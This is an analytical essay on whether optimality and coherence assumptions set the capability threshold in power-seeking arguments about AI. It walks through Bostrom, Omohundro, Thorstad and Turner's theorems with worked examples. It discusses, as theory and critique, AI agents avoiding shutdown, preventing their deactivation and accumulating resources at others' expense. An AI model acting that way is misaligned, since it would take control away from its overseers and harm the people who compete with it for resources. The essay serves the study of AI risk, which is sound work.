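# Do optimality and coherence assumptions set the capability threshold in power-seeking arguments?

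## The claim that capable agents seek power, and when it is meant to apply

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means serve so many ends that most capable agents would pursue them, whatever their final goals. Common examples are survival, money, computing power and raw materials. Writers on AI risk use the thesis to argue that an advanced AI system given a harmless goal could still come into conflict with people, because it would have reason to stay switched on and to gather resources that people also need.

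The claim that capable agents seek power is meant to apply only above some level of ability, called its capability threshold. Its proponents do not, for example, expect a pocket calculator to resist being put away. Much of the dispute over whether the claim applies to today's language models is about where that threshold lies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. An instrumental value is something an agent has reason to want because it serves a final goal, which is a goal the agent has for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) claims that there are several instrumental values whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across very many goals and situations, and that these values are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping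 one's present final goals, improving one's reasoning and knowledge, perfecting one's technology, and acquiring resources.

Money is an everyday example. If one person wants to open a bakery and another wants to sail round the world, a stranger can guess that more money would help both without knowing either goal. Because such guesses don't depend on knowing final goals, the thesis appeals to people who reason about AI systems that do not exist yet. Bostrom offers it as a way to predict something about a superintelligent agent while knowing almost nothing about what it ultimately wants.

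### Power that would help and power that agents pursue

The stranger at the bank has guessed what would be useful to two people, but not what they will do to get it. The philosopher David Thorstad centres his criticism on this gap. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides Bostrom's sentence into two claims, the second inferred from the first. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

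Thorstad remarks that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he might not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals, and a means that serves one of them can do too much damage to the others to be worth using.

Even Goal Pursuit is too weak for the alarming arguments because it doesn't specify how much power agents would seek. Thorstad therefore adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, on which many agents would be likely to pursue these means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue in *AI Survival Stories* that AI systems might want power to some extent, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction, and they compare such systems to nation-states.

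None of this refutes the thesis, but anyone who accepts Goal Realization, as nearly everybody does, needs a further premise about agents to infer Goal Pursuit. The premise must cover whether the agents notice that power would help, whether they can get it without giving up too much, and whether anything else they value keeps them from seeking it.

Much of that premise follows if we assume an idealised agent, always taking the action that scores best by all its goals counted together. A proof that seeking power scores best under most goals then also shows that most such agents would seek power, without a separate argument that they would notice the opportunity or bother to take it. Thorstad observes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume agents that optimise in roughly this way. He says the assumption may not be obvious, and sets it aside to press his point about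 competing goals. But the assumption matters because it determines which agents the inference covers.

### "Sufficiently advanced"

Proponents have usually described the agents the claim covers by their level of ability. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument four years before Bostrom, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He attributes "drives" to "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while switched off, so to serve that goal it should avoid being switched off. It should also acquire more computing power and energy, because they would let it play more or better chess.

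Omohundro's conference presentation, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), hints at how advanced a system must be for the argument to apply. He says it covers "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all the systems that speakers had discussed at that conference, in March 2008. He claims that learning and self-improvement would lead those systems to a common design that has the drives, not that they already resisted their operators. One step of his argument requires only that a system have "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". A system therefore needs little capability to start this process, and the drives appear at some unspecified later point.

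Accounts of Omohundro's claim differ on how capable a system must be for it to apply. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, reads Omohundro as writing about the kind of AI systems that already exist, and calls the worry misguided. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, keep the words "sufficiently advanced" when they restate the claim. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces it to a conditional about chess and the off switch, without mentioning capability.

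Bostrom is more explicit about what ability contributes. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he holds that a more intelligent agent is, other things equal, more likely to recognise which means would serve its goals. For this reason he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence. Agents without efficient technology for gathering resources, he adds, may often find it not worth the effort. On this account, there is no level of ability at which the thesis starts to apply. As ability increases, an agent gradually becomes more likely to see the value of power and to be able to get it without excessive effort. That helps with two parts of the missing premise but does little for the remaining one, since Thorstad's bank robber has noticed the money and could get away with the crime, yet is still reluctant to commit it.

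Humans pose a problem for any version of the thesis that relies on general ability. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (also posted online in part as *AI prediction case study 5*), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine Omohundro's paper as one of five well-known predictions about AI. They separate a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives Omohundro describes, from a strong claim that it very likely would. They think Omohundro gives strong evidence for the weak claim. They use humans as evidence against the strong claim, since many people do not try to become more rational and some reject high-powered careers. A defender of the strong claim then has to say either that generic superintelligent AI systems would have different motives from a significant part of the human race, or that ordinary humans would also develop the drives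 if they were made superintelligent. The second option is a threshold claim, and they find no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

### The threshold defence and the goalposts

Language models have made this vagueness a subject of active dispute. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, opens with an objection to the pessimistic arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system with the breadth of human ability. According to the objection, critics of these arguments have studied how the strongest existing systems work and have a fairly convincing theory of their own, while the pessimistic case is almost purely theoretical, so holding on to it can look like making excuses for an entrenched belief. The essay replies that the critics describe today's systems,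 while the older arguments describe a kind of system that nobody has built. It also treats the mildness of language models as evidence that they lack something general intelligence requires.

Critics argue that attaching conditions to the thesis changes the claim after the fact. The record only partly supports them. Omohundro and Bostrom stated their conditions in 2008 and 2012, well before there were modern language models to test, so neither invented them to defend the thesis against evidence from chatbots.

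Neither of them tied the word "sufficiently" to a level that an outsider could check, so writers can set it almost anywhere. In a footnote about whether AI systems have real goals, Cappelen and colleagues mention a view on which "sufficiently sophisticated" systems include current language models. If someone concludes that a system is below the threshold because it does not seek power, then no well-behaved system can count against the thesis, however capable it is. The defence is legitimate in form, since many true generalisations hold only above some level. But to be convincing, it needs a measure of ability that people can apply without first looking at the behaviour the thesis is supposed to predict.

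Formal versions of the argument seem to offer a capability threshold. They replace words like "advanced" with a mathematical model of an agent, which determines which systems the conclusion covers. The two main models are an agent whose behaviour is optimal for a reward and an agent whose preferences are coherent.

### Optimal for a reward

The terms used to describe optimal behaviour come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical score. A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an agent acting step by step. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. In noughts and crosses against an opponent with fixed habits, for example, the states are the board positions, the actions are moves into empty squares, and the probabilities describe where the opponent is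 likely to reply.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, say 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards that each can expect to collect, usually counting later rewards for less:

value = expected total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here R(s₀) is the reward in the starting state, R(s₁) is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An optimal policy for a given reward function and MDP is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

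Noughts and crosses has fewer than six thousand reachable positions, so an ordinary computer can work through all of them and store the best move for each. The resulting program plays optimally and can do nothing else. It has no tendency to protect itself, because its MDP contains no state in which it is switched off. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, has a model of the world that includes the off switch. The best chess programs beat every human player, although nobody has worked out optimal play from the opening position. Optimality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be highly capable.

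In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove the best-known theorem in this area, that in many MDPs most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. They introduce optimal policies as a "reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. They say they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and they leave extending the theory to policies that real systems learn for later work.

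The theorem sets no capability threshold, but anyone who cites it as a result about advanced AI is treating optimality as one. This is an odd choice for defenders of the classical arguments, who want a threshold that today's systems fall below and future systems will cross. A noughts-and-crosses program can already play optimally, but a system acting in the open world, where nobody can list all the states, let alone search them, will probably never be exactly optimal.

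### Coherent in preferences

The other idealisation, from economics and decision theory, is the expected-utility maximiser. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and an option's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices all maximise expected utility under one such function. Suppose it values a cup of tea at 1, a cup of coffee at 3 and an empty cup at 0. A certain cup of tea has an expected utility of 1, and a coin toss between coffee and an empty cup has 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the agent takes the toss.

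The argument here links capability to coherence without defining one in terms of the other. It holds that agents with incoherent preferences can lose out by their own standards, so capable agents will come to be expected-utility maximisers. If that is right, agents become coherent as a result of becoming capable.

We can infer little about an agent's ability from its coherence alone. The tea and coffee drinker could rank every outcome consistently and still be wrong about which button on the machine brings coffee. An agent can also be capable without being fully coherent. People run armies and companies, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that humans are certainly not expected-utility maximisers, and that financial traders perhaps come closest, though only at work.

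Armstrong and colleagues also suggest a more charitable way to read such models. Economists find supply and demand curves useful even though real buyers and sellers don't behave exactly as the curves describe. An idealised agent could similarly serve as a baseline, with designers explaining how and why a particular AI system would differ from it. Whether this works depends on how agents near the ideal behave. If agents that are only roughly optimal or coherent would still mostly seek power, the idealisation is a convenience and the true threshold is lower, possibly within reach of existing systems. If small departures from the ideal undermine the conclusion, the ideal itself is the threshold, and arguments about "sufficiently advanced" AI have relied on a theorem about a different kind of agent.

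Language models are trained by a process that does not aim directly at either ideal. Developers first train a model to predict text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it assigns a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human judgements, from another model that imitates those judgements, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

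In these terms, the finished model is a policy, and the score served as a reward function during training. Neither stage guarantees that the policy is the best one for that score, or that the model's choices fit a single utility function. Finding out how close training brings a model to either ideal requires studying particular systems, not just the definitions.

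## The theorem about optimal policies

The theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open doesn't involve training. Turner and colleagues posted the paper in 2019 and published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They fix an environment's states and moves, then ask which actions would be best under most possible reward functions. Their results most relevant to the capability threshold are Proposition 6.9, on keeping options open, and Corollary 6.14, on avoiding shutdown.

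### A robot in a building

Turner and colleagues illustrate both with a small environment, which one can picture as a robot in a building. The robot can go three ways from its starting point. One leads straight to "off", a state it can never leave. Another leads through a corridor to a left room with two spots, A and B. The robot can stay at A as long as it likes, but from B it has to step back to A. The third leads through a corridor to a right room with spots C and D, where the robot can stay at either spot or move between them. Once it leaves the start, it can't go back. The environment has eight states, and the result of every move is certain.

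The theorem uses visit distributions to describe what the robot can do before anyone has chosen a reward. A visit distribution records how much time a policy spends in each state, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γᵗ of a visit. With γ = 0.5, a robot that starts at A and stays there makes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 visits to A. If it alternates between A and B, it makes 4/3 visits to A and 2/3 to B. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of visits times reward. If A has a reward of 0.3 and B has 0.9, staying has a value of 0.6 and alternating has a value of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

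In the paper, a state's options are the visit distributions available from it. "Off" has one, A has two, and C has three: stay, go to D and stay there, or alternate between C and D. Staying at whichever of C and D has the higher reward does at least as well as alternating, so alternating is never the single best choice and the proofs can ignore it.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a state on average across many reward functions:

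POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the most that any policy can collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, so POWER is a kind of average reward per step. The agent acts optimally for each reward function drawn, and the results are averaged afterwards, so the averaging does not represent uncertainty on the agent's part.

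Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A robot that is off collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so "off" has POWER 1/2. A robot at C can choose the better of two rewards to collect forever, and the better one averages 2/3, so C has POWER 2/3.

At A the calculation is a little longer. If A has the higher reward the robot stays, and if B does the robot alternates. Either way its next step earns the better of the two rewards, averaging 2/3, and the step after that earns A's reward, averaging 1/2, and so on in turn. Discounting each step by γ gives

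POWER at A = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.61 when γ = 0.5 and falls towards 7/12, about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. So for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the right room gives the robot more POWER than the left, and the left more than "off". With these rewards no state in an eight-state environment can have POWER above 8/9, the average of the highest of eight draws, and to get there the robot would need to be one step from every state and able to stay in each.

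These numbers depend on the uniform distribution. If the distribution includes only reward functions that reward nothing but being off, "off" has the highest POWER in the building. Showing that the right room gives more power without choosing a distribution requires a different way of comparing.

### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions one gets by reshuffling which states have which rewards. If eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has only eight members, one for each place to put the 1. A comparison such as "going right is optimal at least as often as going left" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left. Ties count for neither side. The definition also covers distributions over reward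 functions, reshuffled in the same way.

This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because the definition allows a tie. In the orbit with a single 1, only going left is optimal if the 1 is in the left corridor, at A or B, and only going right is optimal if it is in the right corridor, at C or D. If the 1 is at the start or at "off", neither side has an advantage, so the two sides are tied over the whole orbit.

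If the reward is instead −1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, going left lowers the robot's return when the −1 is in the left corridor or at A, since a robot in the left room has to pass through A sooner or later. Going right lowers it only when the −1 is in the right corridor, because the robot can choose between C and D. So two members of the orbit favour right and one favours left. According to Proposition 6.9, at least as many members favour right as left in every orbit, and strictly more do in at least one. Right also leads to at least as much POWER as left for most reward functions. Both results hold at every discount rate.

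The proof pairs up reward functions. Pick one, R, for which going left is optimal and going right is not. Swap the rewards of the two corridors, swap A's reward with C's and B's with D's, and call the result R′. The right room allows every movement that the left room allows, so whatever the robot could collect on the left under R, it can collect on the right under R′. And whatever it can collect on the left under R′, it could already collect on the right under R. Therefore

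best on the left under R′ ≤ best on the right under R < best on the left under R ≤ best on the right under R′

and right is now better than left. The reward for "off" hasn't moved, and left was at least as good as "off" before the swap, so right is at least as good as "off" after it. Doing the swap again gives back R, so no two reward functions share a partner. Every member of an orbit that favours left therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favours right, and the members favouring left can't be the more numerous.

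A reward function that favors right, however, can be paired with one that doesn't favor left, so more reward functions favor right than left. For example, right is better when the −1 is at A. Swapping A's reward with C's makes the two sides tie, because the robot can avoid C by going to D.

The argument doesn't depend on what the rewards stand for or on giving the agent human motives, and Turner and his coauthors offer it partly as an answer to critics who attribute worries about power-seeking to anthropomorphism. It does require the right side to contain an exact copy of the left. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research hosted by Daniel Filan, Turner gave an everyday example. Before going shopping, you can ring a friend to ask for a lift or ring them to say that you hate them. Everything you could do after the insult you could also do after the request, and the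 request keeps the lift available.

Turner called this requirement "pretty delicate". If the left room allowed even one movement with no counterpart on the right, the proposition wouldn't apply. He suspected that small mismatches would weaken the conclusion only slightly, but had no proof of that.

### How often shutdown is still best

Corollary 6.14 has a condition that is much easier to meet, but it covers only agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. Rewards from any finite stretch of time don't affect that average, so the agent's score depends only on the state where it finally settles or the loop of states it repeats for ever. If the agent can reach at least two states where it can stay put, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere else. If it can reach three, the majority is strict for some orbits. The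 proof again uses a swap, this time of the rewards of two such states.

In the building, the robot can stay put at A, C, D and "off", so the corollary applies to "off". This doesn't imply that shutdown is rarely the best choice. With uniform rewards, one can calculate the exact share of cases in which it is.

If the reward for "off" is x, it beats both C and D with probability x². The best average available in the left room is A's reward a or, if B's reward b is higher, (a + b)/2. The probability that this best average is below x is 3x²/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 2x − x²/2 − 1/2 when x is larger. Multiplying that by x² and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the probability that "off" is optimal, which is 113/480, or about 23.5%. C and D are also single places to stay with independent rewards, so each is optimal with the same probability, and the left room has the remaining probability.

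| Destination | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER as γ approaches 1 | Share of reward functions for which it is the best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 23.5% |
| Left room (POWER at A) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 29.4% |
| Right room (POWER at C) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 47.1% |

So a perfect agent with a randomly drawn reward function would switch itself off nearly a quarter of the time and stay on otherwise, which is consistent with the theorem's claim about "most" reward functions.

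The corollary applies to more than shutdown, as the equal shares of "off" and C suggest. In Turner and colleagues' example, average-optimal robots tend not to end up idling at one particular spot in the centre of a room, though they may well cross it. A robot can't cross "off" and carry on, however, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. An agent that can choose among many places to end up usually prefers one other than shutdown.

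The strength of the tendency depends on how many other states the agent could stay in. If "off" competed with 99 such states, with all rewards drawn independently from the same distribution, it would be best one time in a hundred, by symmetry. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the corollary to Pac-Man, where walking into a ghost ends the game at once and staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings and loops. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's own score. The paper suggests that more complex environments give stronger incentives, but leaves open whether a million valid swaps guarantee anything stronger than one swap does. Whether to count every reshuffled reward function equally is a separate dispute, and a footnote in the paper notes that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

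### Where the proof relies on optimality

The definition of POWER assumes optimality because it uses V*. It averages the value an optimal agent could obtain from a state, whether or not any actual agent would find out how. Turner told Filan that this makes POWER misleading as a measure of real power. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so an optimal agent in your position can win the lottery, but we wouldn't normally say that you have the power to win it. The paper's Appendix C sketches a version of POWER for agents limited to policies they know about.

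Turner described a similar effect from preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. If everyone is already playing as well as possible against everyone else, their POWER adds up to that total, and otherwise it adds up to more. Two bad chess players both have the POWER to win, because either could beat the other's actual moves by playing well. POWER measures how well an agent could do from a position by playing perfectly, so it can be high even for agents with no skill.

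The proof about left and right also relies on optimality. Its chain of inequalities compares the best the robot could do on each side, before and after the swap. We can draw conclusions about what the robot does only if we assume that it takes the better side each time, and so follows the good rewards when they move from one room to the other. A robot that always turned left out of habit would go left under both R and R′, and we could conclude nothing about its behavior from the pairing.

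To take the better side reliably, an agent must meet several further conditions that the formal definition doesn't mention, because a policy is optimal if it scores best, however the agent came by it. The agent has to know the dynamics, meaning which state each action leads to and with what probability. It also has to see which state it is in. A robot whose camera can't distinguish the left corridor from the right can't follow a policy that treats the two differently.

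The agent also has to be able to search for an optimal policy. With three actions in each of eight states, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 policies. Standard methods avoid comparing these one by one, but they still have to work through the states, and an environment with just 100 independent on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

Corollary 6.14 also assumes an unlimited future in which rewards don't lose value with delay. The authors prove that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly increases POWER for a perfectly patient agent also does so for an almost perfectly patient one. They left the matching result about which actions are optimal to future work.

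Assuming perfect optimality weakens the case for power-seeking in one respect. Filan suggested to Turner that an agent trying to calculate as many digits of pi as possible needs many computers, whereas the optimal policy is to write the digits down. Turner didn't think optimality itself was to blame, since he expected similar tendencies from agents that choose in other ways. He attributed the problem to models that leave out an agent's reasoning about its own thinking.

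On either diagnosis, the theorem gives no reason to acquire computing power to think better. So it doesn't cover improving one's reasoning, which is on Bostrom's list, or the extra computing power that Omohundro's chess robot wanted to improve its play. It also doesn't cover the paper's opening example, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent turning the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. An optimal agent that could write text would write out the proof, so only a limited agent has this motive to seek resources.

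### Optimal in which environment?

A policy is optimal for a given reward function in a given MDP. Changing either can make the policy optimal or stop it being optimal without any change in the agent, so optimality is not a level of ability that systems reach or fall short of. For example, if every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including acting at random.

Changing the environment has less obvious effects. Suppose the designer's model of the building leaves out the right-hand corridor. The robot can now choose only between the left room and "off", and an average-optimal robot goes to "off" for 5/12 (about 42%) of the uniform reward functions, instead of 23.5%. The robot is optimal in both versions, so its tendency to avoid shutdown has changed only because the model has. Similarly, a robot that correctly heads for A in the smaller model is no longer optimal if the model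 includes a C with a higher reward, even though it hasn't lost any skill.

For the same reason, the noughts-and-crosses program's perfect play is no evidence either way about resistance to shutdown. The maps that would matter for that include people, buildings and electricity supplies.

Even the choice of what to record about a state can change the result. Filan asked Turner what happens in Pac-Man if every game ends with the same blank "game over" screen, rather than one that shows the final score or board. A player who survives the ghost then ends up at the same screen as one who doesn't, so the variety of final states disappears. Turner agreed that average-optimal policies would then have no general tendency to stay alive, and that such perfectly patient agents are a bad model of what one expects smart agents to do there. He suggested considering agents that discount the future slightly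 instead. This is a sensible fix for Pac-Man, but it means giving up the easy condition of Corollary 6.14 and checking again whether the discounted options on one side contain a copy of those on the other.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

The theorem isn't true by definition, though it may seem so because power is the ability to achieve goals and optimal agents achieve their goals. Turner and colleagues show this in Appendix B with a case in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal less often.

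A layout that reproduces their numbers has three places in a row, X, Y and Z. The agent can stay at any of them, and can move from X to Y and from Y to Z but not back. It starts outside and can step to X or straight to Y. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the POWER of a place is the average value of the highest reward the agent can reach from it. This is 3/4 for X, which leads to all three places, and 2/3 for Y, which leads to two. So stepping to X seeks more POWER, but it is optimal only when X has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. When Y or Z is best, going through X wastes a step, so a patient agent goes straight to Y.

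Turner gave Filan the example of a teleporter that can take you anywhere on Earth except one spot. Taking a moment to upgrade it to reach that spot too would slightly increase your power, but most people want to go somewhere else and would skip the upgrade. The paper's explanation is that POWER depends on the average optimal value, which a large gain for a few goals can raise, whereas how often an action is optimal is more like a median. The example also appears in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

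POWER and optimality do go together at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of final states and one set contains a copy of the other. Most reward functions then favour the larger set, which also gives more POWER. The row of places isn't such a fork, because Y and Z can be reached both ways. The authors think forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible, and being switched off is an obvious example. But anyone using the theorem to predict that an agent will gather some resource has to show that the agent is at a fork, not just that the resource would be useful. Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue therefore applies even to perfect agents with a single goal.

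### What the authors claimed at the time

Besides not saying when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible, the paper notes that most real tasks are only partially observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It says its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". It also says that researchers don't yet understand formally if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. An MDP models only one agent and treats everyone else as part of the environment. In the interview, Filan raised the concern that gaining power can also empower others, as when someone invents the computer and sells copies to everybody. Turner had no formal answer for such cases, though he expected the easy ways of gaining power in a competitive world to involve taking it from somebody.

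The authors also say that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and conjecture that nearly patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, but they "expect the key conclusions to generalize" because reinforcement learning research aims to improve learned policies towards optimality. That is a fairly weak reason, since a policy can come very close to the optimal value and still take a different branch from the optimal policy when the two branches are worth almost the same.

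Turner was more reserved when he spoke to Filan. He said the paper by itself shouldn't be a significant update about the risk from real-world AI, because it assumes optimal policies and full observability. He thought his newer, then unpublished results showed that the tendency is about choosing between outcomes, with optimality only a special case. In May 2023 he added a much harsher note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that had introduced the theorem, calling it correct in its narrow claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". The newer results became *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. According to its abstract, trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward.

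## Agents that are not optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so the theorem about optimal policies is relevant to real AI only if something like it holds for less capable agents. Turner has tried two ways of finding out, with different coauthors. One is to measure power by what an agent of limited skill could achieve. The other is to look for decision rules, other than always taking the best option, that the swapping argument still covers.

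### Power for an agent that is still learning

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a limited agent in Appendix C of the 2021 paper. In their example, an agent with 10^(10^10) available actions makes two moves. The first takes it to a left or a right branch, with half of the actions leading to each, and the second takes it to one of five final states, where it stays. On the left, half the actions lead to the first state and half to the second. On the right, one action leads to the third state, one to the fourth, and all the others to the fifth. An agent that learns by trying random actions soon finds the first, second and fifth states, but it won't find the third or fourth in any reasonable time.

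Ordinary POWER assumes optimal play, so it counts the two rare states whether or not the agent can find them. The appendix instead uses the value of the policy the agent would actually follow, roughly the best one it knows about. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is perfectly patient, the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1), which gives these values:

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER on the left | POWER on the right | Average chance of going right |
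|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The half-trained agent in the middle row goes left for two reward functions out of three. Like the fully trained agent, it is going where it knows how to reach more states. An observer with a complete map would think it was giving up power, since the right branch has more POWER in the ordinary sense throughout. What counts as seeking power therefore depends on what the agent can do, and here the predicted direction reverses as the agent learns. Someone who saw the half-trained agent prefer the left couldn't infer that it would still do so after more training.

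The start is also worth more to the agent as it learns, rising from 1/2 to 5/6, although the environment hasn't changed. Turner and colleagues conclude that limited agents gain power by improving the policies they know as well as by moving to better places. This allows for Bostrom's point about improving one's reasoning and knowledge, which the theorem about optimal policies couldn't cover. But the appendix, which gives a definition and an example, doesn't prove that limited agents tend to seek this kind of power. An agent that has never come across the rare states has no estimate of what they are worth, so it has no reason under its current policy to look for them.

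The modified measure is also harder to apply because it requires knowing what the agent would do for every reward function. For a trained system, that is usually what we want to predict.

### Retargetability

The proof about the left and right rooms assumed that the robot takes the better side both before and after the swap. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that a much weaker assumption is enough. They consider any procedure that takes in a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives a probability of choosing from each set of outcomes. The procedure is simply retargetable from a set A to a set B if a single reshuffling turns every parameter that makes it more likely to choose from A than from B into one that makes it more likely to choose from B than from A.

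This definition doesn't require the procedure to choose well, yet the pairing argument still works, so in every orbit at least as many parameters favour B as favour A.

Their main illustration is a version of Pac-Man with three endings, in which Pac-Man dies to a nearby ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. A contains only death, and B contains the two fruits. Suppose Pac-Man maximises utility and assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, so he walks into the ghost. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, he goes for the cherry, and if we swap those of death and the apple, he goes for the apple. The only other arrangement that leads to death gives 0 to the cherry and 5 to the apple, and the same swaps turn it into two more arrangements that lead to fruit. So two of the six arrangements lead to death and four to fruit.

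The majority is two to one because two swaps are available here instead of one. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure multiply retargetable if n reshufflings each reverse a preference for A, the procedure accepts all the reshuffled parameters, and no two reshufflings lead to the same parameter. Theorem 3.6 then guarantees that, in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. This answers the 2021 paper's open question about a million valid swaps. If going right offers 500 copies of everything available on the left, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

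Finding two reshufflings that work isn't enough for a two-to-one majority, because their results must also not overlap. Suppose the parameter is an arrangement of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the agent dies if the order is 132, 213 or 321 and eats fruit otherwise. Swapping the first number of any fatal arrangement with either of the others leads to fruit. But these six swaps produce only three different arrangements, so half the orbit still leads to death. The paper's appendix uses a similar example to show this.

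### Satisficers and other choosers

Many procedures meet the condition. Theorem A.13 covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the number of options and their expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the whole set of options unchanged. It includes utility minimisers, because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative. It also includes Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its utility, and quantilisers, which choose at random from some top fraction of the options.

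Before the joint paper, Turner had worked out the case of satisficers, agents that choose at random among all options above some threshold. These agents can still tend to seek power, even though they settle for "good enough" rather than maximising. Suppose an agent must make at least 100 paperclips, and nearly all the ways of doing so require it to stay switched on. If it chooses among them at random, it will nearly always stay switched on. A modest target lowers the score the agent needs, but does not favour plans that require little power.

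The Pac-Man example allows an exact comparison. Each row below covers the two arrangements that give death the same utility, and each entry is the chance that Pac-Man dies.

| Utility of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer (threshold 3) | Boltzmann (temperature 1) | Random outcome | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.993 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.007 | 1/3 | 1 |
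| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The stubborn agent chooses death whatever its utility function, and Turner and Tadepalli give it as their example of an agent that isn't retargetable. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to eat fruit, but in four of the six arrangements the two are equally likely. The theorem allows such ties, as the 2021 definition of "most" did.

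All the other columns average exactly 1/3 because their procedures depend only on the utilities, not on what the outcomes are. Reshuffling the utilities among the outcomes therefore reshuffles the probabilities in the same way, so each of the three outcomes has the same average probability over all the arrangements, whether the agent maximises, minimises or chooses at random.

### A tendency that takes no skill to have

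The random chooser trivially satisfies the definition of retargetability. It is never more likely to choose death than fruit, so it has no preference for death that would need to be reversed. It tends to survive only because there are two fruits and one ghost. An agent can therefore tend to survive under most parameters just because more of the outcomes involve survival, and in that case the tendency doesn't indicate any ability.

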